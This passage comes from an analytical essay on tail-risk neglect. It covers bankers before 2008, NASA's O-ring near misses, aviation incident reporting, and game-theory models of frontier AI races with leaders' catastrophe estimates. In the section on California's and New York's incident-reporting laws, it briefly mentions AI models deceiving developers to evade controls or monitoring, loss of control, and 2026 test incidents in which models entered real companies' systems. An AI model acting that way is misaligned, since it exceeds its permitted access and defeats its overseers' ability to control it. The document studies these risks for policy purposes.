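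The finding concerns shareholders, who knew less than the bankers. But it weakens the idea that bankers took these risks against shareholders' wishes, and that stronger shareholder control would have stopped them. Shareholders who don't see a danger will not restrain the managers creating it, and may even encourage them. Market prices gave little warning for the same reason. Baron and Xiong note that insuring American banks' debts was unusually cheap in 2006 and early 2007, and suggest that regulators should watch lending growth rather than market prices.

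### What executives took out before the crash

The case for incentives rests heavily on two investment banks. Bear Stearns had to sell itself to JPMorgan in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. Commentators often cited their chiefs as proof of honest error, because each had lost more than $900 million on paper since his firm's shares peaked in early 2007. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at each firm had received since 2000:

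| Top five executives, in January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |

The two executive teams took out about $1.4 billion and $1.0 billion, far more than their holdings had been worth at the start. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief, made $461 million from share sales alone. People who held the firms' shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither firm recovered any of the bonuses, although most of the record profits behind them had disappeared.

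These executives sold shares regularly. Excluding one person at each firm whose final holdings are unknown, the Bear Stearns team sold 8.1 million shares from 2000 to 2007 and still held 6.8 million in 2008. The Lehman team sold 23.5 million and held 18.8 million. Both firms generally made executives wait five years before selling shares they received as pay, the same delay that made almost no difference to a gambling trader's expected bonus in Noe and Young's example.

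Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who still held so many shares had not foreseen the collapse, and that a failure to recognise the risks may have driven their decisions. But they argue that people who can regularly turn recent results into cash have a reason to improve those results, even if this makes a very large loss more likely at some unknown date. The executives' eventual losses therefore do not rule out incentives as a cause.

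That argument is sound, but the figures can't show that incentives changed anyone's behaviour. Bebchuk and colleagues studied two failed firms without comparing them to firms that survived. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared banks and found no reliable link between bonuses and losses. However, they measured pay and shareholdings in 2006, so they did not test whether banks whose executives had cashed out more in previous years took greater risks.

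### How far the two accounts fit together

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treat the two readings as rival hypotheses, but researchers on both sides agree that the crash surprised the executives. They disagree about the earlier decisions to expand the mortgage business. Executives might have expected several good years and given little thought to a distant disaster, and they might have taken more care if they had known they would have to return their bonuses. The evidence on managers' home purchases and chief executives' shareholdings does not rule out this possibility.

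Incentives may also have shaped these beliefs, since badly designed pay can distort what people think, as Cheng and colleagues point out. A trader whose bonus depends on selling mortgage securities has little reason to look for their flaws, and coworkers in the same position will tend to confirm his optimism. He may then buy a second home because he sincerely believes in the housing market. Cheng and colleagues' tests can detect this kind of optimism but can't show whether it came from the pay or from an ordinary mistake.

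On balance, the evidence for mistaken belief is stronger. It comes from larger samples with comparison groups, and the returns on bank shares are hard to explain otherwise. Incentives remain a plausible reason why so few people corrected the mistake.

### Why penalties may not work

The safety measure in the worked example costs 3 a year and cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1%. A manager who knows those odds will pay for it if his penalty for a disaster is more than 150, because 0.02 × 150 = 3. If he believes the odds are only a tenth as high, the measure seems to cut the risk by just 0.2 percentage points. He will then pay for it only if the penalty is more than 1,500, which may be more than he could pay. If he has never considered the disaster, no penalty will be large enough to change his decision.

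Whether a penalty could have influenced the bankers depends on which mistake they made. According to Baron and Xiong, Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen argued in 2012 that the leading investment banks knew a housing crash was possible but gave it too low a probability. A severe enough penalty might have influenced such bankers, but it would have had no direct effect on bankers who didn't consider a crash at all, like those in Gennaioli and colleagues' model. People who openly acknowledge a danger, as some heads of AI companies do, should be easier to influence, provided they could pay the penalty.

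Penalties might still work indirectly, by giving people a reason to look for dangers they would otherwise miss, but the evidence from before 2008 is discouraging. The mortgage managers had their own homes at stake and the bank chiefs had many times their annual pay at stake, yet most of them apparently did not see the crash coming. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing bankers' pay may not be enough to prevent another crisis. Their conclusion challenges both the pay rules introduced after 2008 and proposals for greater owner liability.

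A regulator can use capital requirements to make a bank fund more of its lending with its owners' money, so that the bank can absorb losses its managers do not expect. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks with more capital at the end of 2006 had better returns during the crisis. But the regulator has to recognise the danger, or at least leave a generous margin for dangers nobody has recognised. The minimum for the main measure of capital was 4% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets. Every bank for which Fahlenbrach and Stulz had this figure exceeded the minimum, and the average was 9.7%.

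## Near misses in the space shuttle programme and in commercial aviation

Unlike bankers before 2008, who had no recent experience of a nationwide fall in house prices, engineers on the American space shuttle could examine physical evidence of danger after most flights. A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, partly by luck. People can learn about a tail risk from a near miss without suffering the loss, but only if they treat it as a warning. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, instead took damaged parts as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate damage. American aviation built a system for collecting reports of near misses, and flying became much safer, though reporting was only one of the reasons.

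### The shuttle's damaged seals

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary ring and a secondary one as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load instead of closing. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the basic design did not change.

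Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. By the end of 1983, inspectors had found signs of hot gas at the seals on two of the eight flights whose boosters they recovered. Over the next two years, they found such signs on 12 of 15 flights. Much of the increase probably came from a change in leak testing. Technicians had begun to test the seals at higher air pressure, which blew holes in the putty that protected them.

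By December 1982, NASA had also accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive a single failure, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers told the Commission they had still expected the secondary ring to work in all but extreme cases. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle programme, admitted he knew of no experience showing this.

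After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol argued that there was a safety margin. It calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had held in the laboratory. NASA accepted the argument and kept flying with a margin of about 5%. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the formula for predicting erosion was off by a factor of two for some of the data it was based on.

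Feynman also objected to the "safety factor of three" that officials claimed for the seals, based on a flight where erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth that caused failure. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

In April 1985, a primary O-ring failed and gas reached the secondary one. In July, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved, but the booster manager waived it for each later flight.

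Data from earlier flights also linked cold weather to damage in the seals between booster segments, the type that failed on Challenger. Hot gas had reached these seals on all four flights launched below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer flights with recovered boosters. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided split about once in 250 tries. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers warned of the cold the night before the launch, but company executives and NASA's project managers rejected a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters. When they discussed temperature that night, the managers compared only the flights with damage, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The link to cold appears only when the undamaged flights are included.

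### What 24 safe returns could prove

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights counted 121 failures. Feynman thought even careful work was unlikely to get the rate down to 1 in 1,000.

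Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe returns. Those returns were weak evidence for the managers' estimate of the risk over the higher estimate of 1 in 100, because even at 1 in 100 there is a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have given the managers' figure only a 56% chance of being right after the 24 flights. The damaged seals were much better evidence about the risk. Feynman argued that if the true risk were high, flights would show troubles and near failures well before a disaster, and the shuttle's flights had shown them.

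The shuttle's record supports the engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The second loss was Columbia in 2003, after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had also come loose on earlier flights, and those shuttles had returned safely.

Investigators who know which part failed can easily find warnings about it, so the history of the seals might look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Feynman therefore also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found a similar loosening of standards. The original rule allowed a part to fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failure. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA allowed blades to run for as long as the earliest cracked ones had. Some officials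 then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own procedures and not knowingly risked the crew's lives. Once they had approved a small departure from the design and the shuttle had returned safely, that departure became the standard for judging the next one. Michael Weeks, who gave final approval to the 1983 waiver, told the Commission that people in the programme had considered the boosters among their least worrying components.

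Feynman, less charitably, suggested that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for an outside audience. Interviews with two NASA officials also provided some evidence of schedule pressure. They indicated that NASA granted the waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, although Weeks denied any connection. On the whole, the record fits mistaken belief better than a calculated gamble. But NASA both ran the flights and approved exceptions to its own rules, so a manager who wanted to keep to the schedule had little reason to question a comforting belief.

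### Experiments on how people judge near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people outside a crisis also treat near misses as successes. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, while ratings after a failure differed significantly. An organisation that judges managers this way will promote lucky managers as well as careful ones.

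In further experiments, participants made risky choices themselves. In one simulation, students operated a Mars rover and were paid according to the results. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but also reading about earlier near misses made one group more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, even though their estimates of the probability of failure had not necessarily fallen. Better forecasts alone may therefore not solve the problem, because someone can know the correct probability and still take more risk after a near miss.

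In *Bold or reckless?*, a study by a different team, participants read about an employee whose gamble at work had paid off and a colleague who had avoided the risk. On a scale where 50% meant that both were equally likely, they rated the gambler's likelihood of being the one promoted at 79% on average, and of being the one laid off in a downsizing at 27%. The employees were hypothetical, and the gambles were successes rather than near misses, but Dillon and Tinsley's finding suggests that observers often fail to distinguish the two.

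How a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) discusses research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took greater risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to protect themselves.

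### How aviation collects its near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain a few weeks earlier. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that this airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told pilots at other airlines.

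The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to this failure. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report any incident they were involved in or saw that they believe compromised safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funds the system, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Linda Connell, who directed the system, told the pilots' association AOPA that naming NASA in the legislation had helped build pilots' trust.

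Reporting also brings limited immunity. The FAA may still record a pilot's unintentional violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets certain conditions. According to NASA (2021), the pilot must send the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and must have had no violation in the previous five years. The incident must not reveal a lack of competence. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents are not protected.

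NASA's analysts remove identifying details from reports before sharing them. The reporting system has received more than 2 million reports and produced over 6,000 safety alerts, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to send in. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to notice weak signals and form hypotheses, and distinguishes it from whistleblowing and enforcement.

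### From reports to repairs

Someone still has to act on the reports. In 1997, two national commissions recommended cutting the accident rate by 80% within ten years, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members identify the types of accident that pose the greatest risk to life, trace their causes and compare possible fixes by likely benefit and practicality. They agree on which to adopt, then check whether the risk falls.

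The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) ranks types of accident by "full planeload equivalents", in which a crash that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. The 65 accidents it covers total 13.9. Component failures outside the engines, loss of control in flight and flying into terrain rank highest. One of the team's early fixes was a cockpit system that warns pilots of terrain ahead, which the FAA also made compulsory on most airliners.

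Most of the team's fixes are voluntary, but inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team has identified, and may increase surveillance of an airline that has not. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* describes these checks and reports that the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

An FAA article published by NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator, attributes that fall to the team's cooperative approach. But flying was already becoming safer. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved in each of the past five decades. The underlying study, by Arnold Barnett of MIT and colleagues, found one death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to ScienceBlog's *Airline safety continues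 to improve, new MIT study shows*.

Barnett's long-run world trend is a fall in risk of about 7% a year, whereas an 83% fall over ten years is about 16% a year. If American aviation had followed the world trend, its risk would have fallen by about half over the decade, so the extra improvement was roughly a third of the original risk. That is a generous estimate of what the Safety Team achieved, because fatal crashes are so few that one or two can change a decade's figures. Confidential reporting probably helped, but its effect is even harder to separate from the rest of the 83% fall. Reporting began two decades before the Safety Team, so it may have contributed to the long-run trend, and the team also relied on accident investigations and new equipment.

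Airlines also miss some kinds of warning. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007, and Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* summarises their results. Airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but tended to overlook others. In March 2000, a Southwest airliner landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach that pilots had used before without trouble. It ran off the short runway and stopped near a petrol station.

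### Whether AI's reporting laws follow the same design

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". New York's deadline is much shorter, but both laws differ from the aviation system in more important ways:

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
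|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Frontier developers, though the public may report too | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which cannot punish them | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | None, but ten days to qualify for immunity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
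| Effect on penalties | Protects people who report honest mistakes | Fines for failing to report, with no immunity for reporting | Fines for failing to report, with no immunity for reporting |
| Near misses | Included | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, doesn't require harm, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law largely follows the same definitions. The incidents in 2026 in which AI models entered real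 companies' systems during tests would probably not have qualified, since they injured nobody.

Aircraft operators must also immediately report any accident, and certain serious incidents, to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The AI laws resemble this duty more than they resemble NASA's confidential system, and it would be unfair to expect one rule to serve both purposes. But even this aviation rule covers some events that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight, whereas a developer can comply with either AI law without disclosing most of its near misses.

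California does provide some of the other protections. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires the state to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. It also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they disclose a serious danger. Aviation's immunity would not transfer as easily, because it protects individuals from a regulator, whereas an AI researcher may have more to fear from an employer. Immunity for the company could weaken its incentive to take care, unless the law excluded serious harm and deliberate violations, as aviation's rules do.

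Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain. An airline pilot's report is one of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a technical description of an incident may be enough to identify the company. A neutral recipient could still investigate privately and warn the other developers about the weakness without publishing the details. Neither law creates a body like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, where competitors agree on fixes and check whether they work.

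In the airline study, airlines learned best from near misses that resembled past accidents. AI has had no catastrophe to compare near misses with, so developers would have to decide in advance which harmless-looking events demand a response, such as a model gaining access to a system outside its test. Otherwise they could do what NASA did with the O-rings and accept more trouble each time nothing terrible happens.

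## How a race changes a developer's choice, and whether neglect is the right word

NASA's managers were under pressure to meet a launch schedule. Frontier developers also face pressure from one another, which can lead a developer to accept a risk it understands and would prefer to avoid.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize, is 1% if both test their models fully and 2% if either rushes. A developer that rushes while its rival tests wins 70% of the time. Otherwise the odds are even. Each developer can then expect the following:

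| | If the rival tests | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 49.5 | 29.4 |
| Rush | 68.6 | 49.0 |

Each developer has a higher expected payoff if it rushes, whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each then expects 49, slightly less than the 49.5 it would expect if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers lose only 1 between them, but if a catastrophe would cost the public 10,000, the extra percentage point of risk costs the public an expected 100, as much as the prize.

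Even a much larger risk might not stop them. If its rival tests, a developer that can lose only the prize gains by rushing as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 29%.

Even developers that would bear the full loss might rush. Suppose each would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. Rushing against a rival that tests now worsens a developer's expected result from −50.5 to −131.4. But if the rival is already rushing, the risk is 2% either way, and joining in improves the expected result from −170.6 to −151 because it raises the chance of winning. Both testing and both rushing are now stable outcomes, as in the game known as a stag hunt, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

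*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to build superhuman AI is a stag hunt for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Suppose winning brings a gain of W, a disaster brings a loss of D, and p is the chance that whoever builds the AI causes a disaster. If nobody builds it, nobody gains or loses. Building it alone is then worse than everyone holding back if p is greater than W ÷ (W + D). This threshold is 10% for someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1% for someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, a developer has no reason to break an agreement that it trusts its rivals to keep.

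Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can occur. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

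*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The reasoning depends on the assumption that whoever comes second has no chance of controlling the technology, so even a slim chance is worth taking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves the racer's own interests, arguing that people may overestimate what the winner gains and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

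### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams of differing capability that can each gain speed by giving up safety. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and only that team's precautions affect the chance of disaster. The result depends on how much capability counts compared with risk-taking, and on "enmity", or how much each team would mind losing to another.

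In a hypothetical race between two teams with maximum enmity, each team can gain as much from taking risks as from ability, and neither knows who is ahead. Each takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero. If enmity stays at its maximum but both teams learn their own and each other's capability, the risk rises to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

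Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed and the risk of disaster increases. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra on safety. This complicates proposals to restrict computing power.

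*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer goes past some unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A developer with tighter restrictions than its rivals becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, so all of them loosen to the same level. The developer that most wants to win sets that level, however cautious the others are.

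Polborn found that a single developer would be safe, two rivals would be the worst case, and further rivals would reduce the danger. With more rivals, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but dying in a catastrophe is just as bad. The result holds if nobody values winning more than they fear the catastrophe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit, chosen to maximise their joint profits, would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If the assumed risk from racing is 25% instead, the common limit would cut it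 to about 4%.

The models' formulas give the following chances of catastrophe for particular assumptions. They are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Model | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues: maximum enmity, nobody knows how capable anyone is | 50% | 80% |
| Armstrong and colleagues: half the enmity, ability counts five times as much, each team knows only its own | 3.0% | 1.3% |
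| Polborn: winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Gan: main version | 53% | 81% |

Much of the disagreement is about how much danger a new rival adds. In Polborn's model, a newcomer adds none of its own, because only the loosest restrictions matter. This suits a danger that is either present or absent for everybody, such as the possibility, feared among Manhattan Project physicists, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In Gan's main version, as the number of developers grows, each is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and so has less reason to slow down. In Gan's other version, where every newcomer adds a full share of danger, individual developers sometimes slowed down, but the total risk still rose in every case from one developer to five.

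AI models from different companies can fail in different ways, so more developers probably mean more risk. But the case for merging five companies into two is weaker than the case for a rule that binds all five, because Polborn's model supports the opposite conclusion about mergers.

Competition can either speed up deployment or delay it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that an advantage for the first company to deploy can cause a race to the bottom, but that companies may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience.

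### When the most optimistic developer decides

A dangerous release can happen even if nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take an action that affects them all. If each relies on their own judgment, the action will happen more often than is best for the group.

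Suppose five well-meaning developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release its model. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Schubert (2022) gives other examples, including the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility that one country might try to cool the climate on its own.

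The curse is a form of mistaken belief, but it can set off a race. The developer that most underestimates the danger deploys first, and its rivals then have a competitive reason to follow, even if they judged the danger more accurately. Developers could weaken the curse by sharing evidence about what makes their models dangerous. News about how capable each other's models are could instead increase the danger, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

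Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give more weight to the group's view. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, history doesn't clearly support this advice. Deferring to the group would also stop people from acting alone when the group is wrong.

### Leaders who state the odds

Many people who build or study frontier AI have publicly estimated the danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Neel Nanda's estimate comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), and Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, collects the others below. They are not all estimates of the same event:

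| Who | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–50% | AI destroys humanity |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | 50% | "Doom" soon after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
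| 1,580 AI researchers, in a 2024 survey | At least 10%, according to over half of them | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power |

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has also given odds of at least 10%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have criticised quoting a "P(Doom)". Even so, Altman has called the risk "not zero" and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible".

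Simple ignorance can't explain what these leaders do. Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But an organisation can neglect a risk even while its chief executive states the odds accurately. In the two-developer example, both sides know the odds and rush anyway.

Stated odds may also influence behaviour less than they should. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that some executives accept the argument in the abstract without really expecting a disaster. This is speculation about what they believe, but it fits Erev's finding that people gamble more after a few harmless rounds, even when they are shown the odds.

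Other fields treat much smaller risks as serious. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from COVID-19. American policymakers typically value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person.

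These comparisons leave out AI's possible benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for those benefits, which include protection from other dangers. He calls this figure his "Faust parameter", and Häggström (2025) discusses it in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. An executive who puts the risk at 10% or more and still develops AI must either accept a much higher risk than Aaronson would for those benefits, or believe that stopping while others continue would achieve little.

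Rivalry makes the second belief plausible. UChicago Harris reports that the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can explain why some leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development, because rules for everyone would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down is consistent with this. But Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and should "just slow down".

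Competition excuses a developer only for leaving out precautions that would have made it fall behind. If it skips a cheap safety measure that would not have delayed a release, neglect is the right word. When the measure would have lost it the lead, the neglect is more the industry's than the developer's, because no single company could have corrected it.

### Whether a risk of 10% is a tail

A tail risk is one that is unlikely in any one period. A risk of 10% or more can still fit that description, because many of these estimates cover years or decades. A 25% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 2.8% a year, close to the 3% annual chance of disaster for the business in the first worked example. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. If the same 10% is spread over 30 model releases, people deciding whether to release one model would see a risk of about 0.35%, which looks very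 much like a tail risk.

The total risk grows so large because developers judge each release separately. Häggström points out that anyone who accepts a 2% risk of extinction for one model would presumably accept it again for the next, and for every other company's models. After 35 such releases, the chance of extinction would exceed 50%.

The danger may not be spread evenly over the race, though. Gan assumes that three-quarters of it comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. A good safety record in the early months would then be almost no guide to the risk at the end, which would be too high to call a tail risk. Kokotajlo's estimate of 80% is far too high to count as one. Someone who believed it and kept building would be reckless, and "tail-risk neglect" would be too mild a description.

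### Whether a careful developer should stay in front

Developers often say that if they stopped, someone else would build the technology anyway. In June 2025, Musk said he had entered the field because advanced AI was coming whether or not he took part, and he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A more ambitious version of the argument is that a careful developer makes everyone safer by leading, because a less careful one would otherwise lead.

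This is true only if the developer's extra care removes more risk than the developer adds by speeding up everyone else. Suppose the less careful company would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time, the careful one would do so 3% of the time, and the careful one would finish first in 60% of races. Its presence then lowers the risk from 5% to 3.8%. If it also adds more than 1.2 percentage points of risk by speeding up the race, everyone would have been safer without it.

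Some research supports the idea that the leader in a race can be more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when the teams know how capable they all are, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among people playing a simple game. In each round, players could advance one step safely, or one and a half steps at the risk of a setback. Those who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, but those who fell behind were still tempted to make them, and players were more likely to take risks after an opponent had done so. A careful leader may therefore make its rivals less careful. The game can't show how people would treat a risk of shared catastrophe, because an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it.

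Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a careful developer could also reduce the danger by easing the race rather than winning it. If the developer can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A public project that puts safety first could have the same effect.

Gan estimated the effect of one developer slowing down alone. When one of three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. On these assumptions, slowing down alone is useful but a poor substitute for a rule. However, Gan treats all the developers as equally careful, so the model leaves out the extra danger of letting a less careful one take the lead.

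A developer's confidence in its own safety is weak evidence that it should lead. Every company can believe it is the most careful, but at most one can be right. The unilateralist's curse weakens this evidence further, because the companies that choose to enter the race tend to be those most optimistic about their own precautions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that AI researchers now often say China would build the technology if they didn't, but that they did not give this reason when OpenAI began. The reason may still be a good one, but because they adopted it late, it is less likely to be what motivated them.

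### Sceptics of the estimates

If the danger is imaginary, the race is ordinary competition and developers have no tail risk to neglect. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, says he isn't worried. He also runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Other critics suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments to shut out smaller competitors.

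Alexander replies that academics with no company ties are just as concerned, and that several leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. This answers the charge of insincerity well, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct. Häggström, who believes the risk is well into double digits, accepts that there are no reliable estimates of the danger from releasing a new model. The models of racing can't provide such estimates either. Gan's 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of only 5 to 10%.

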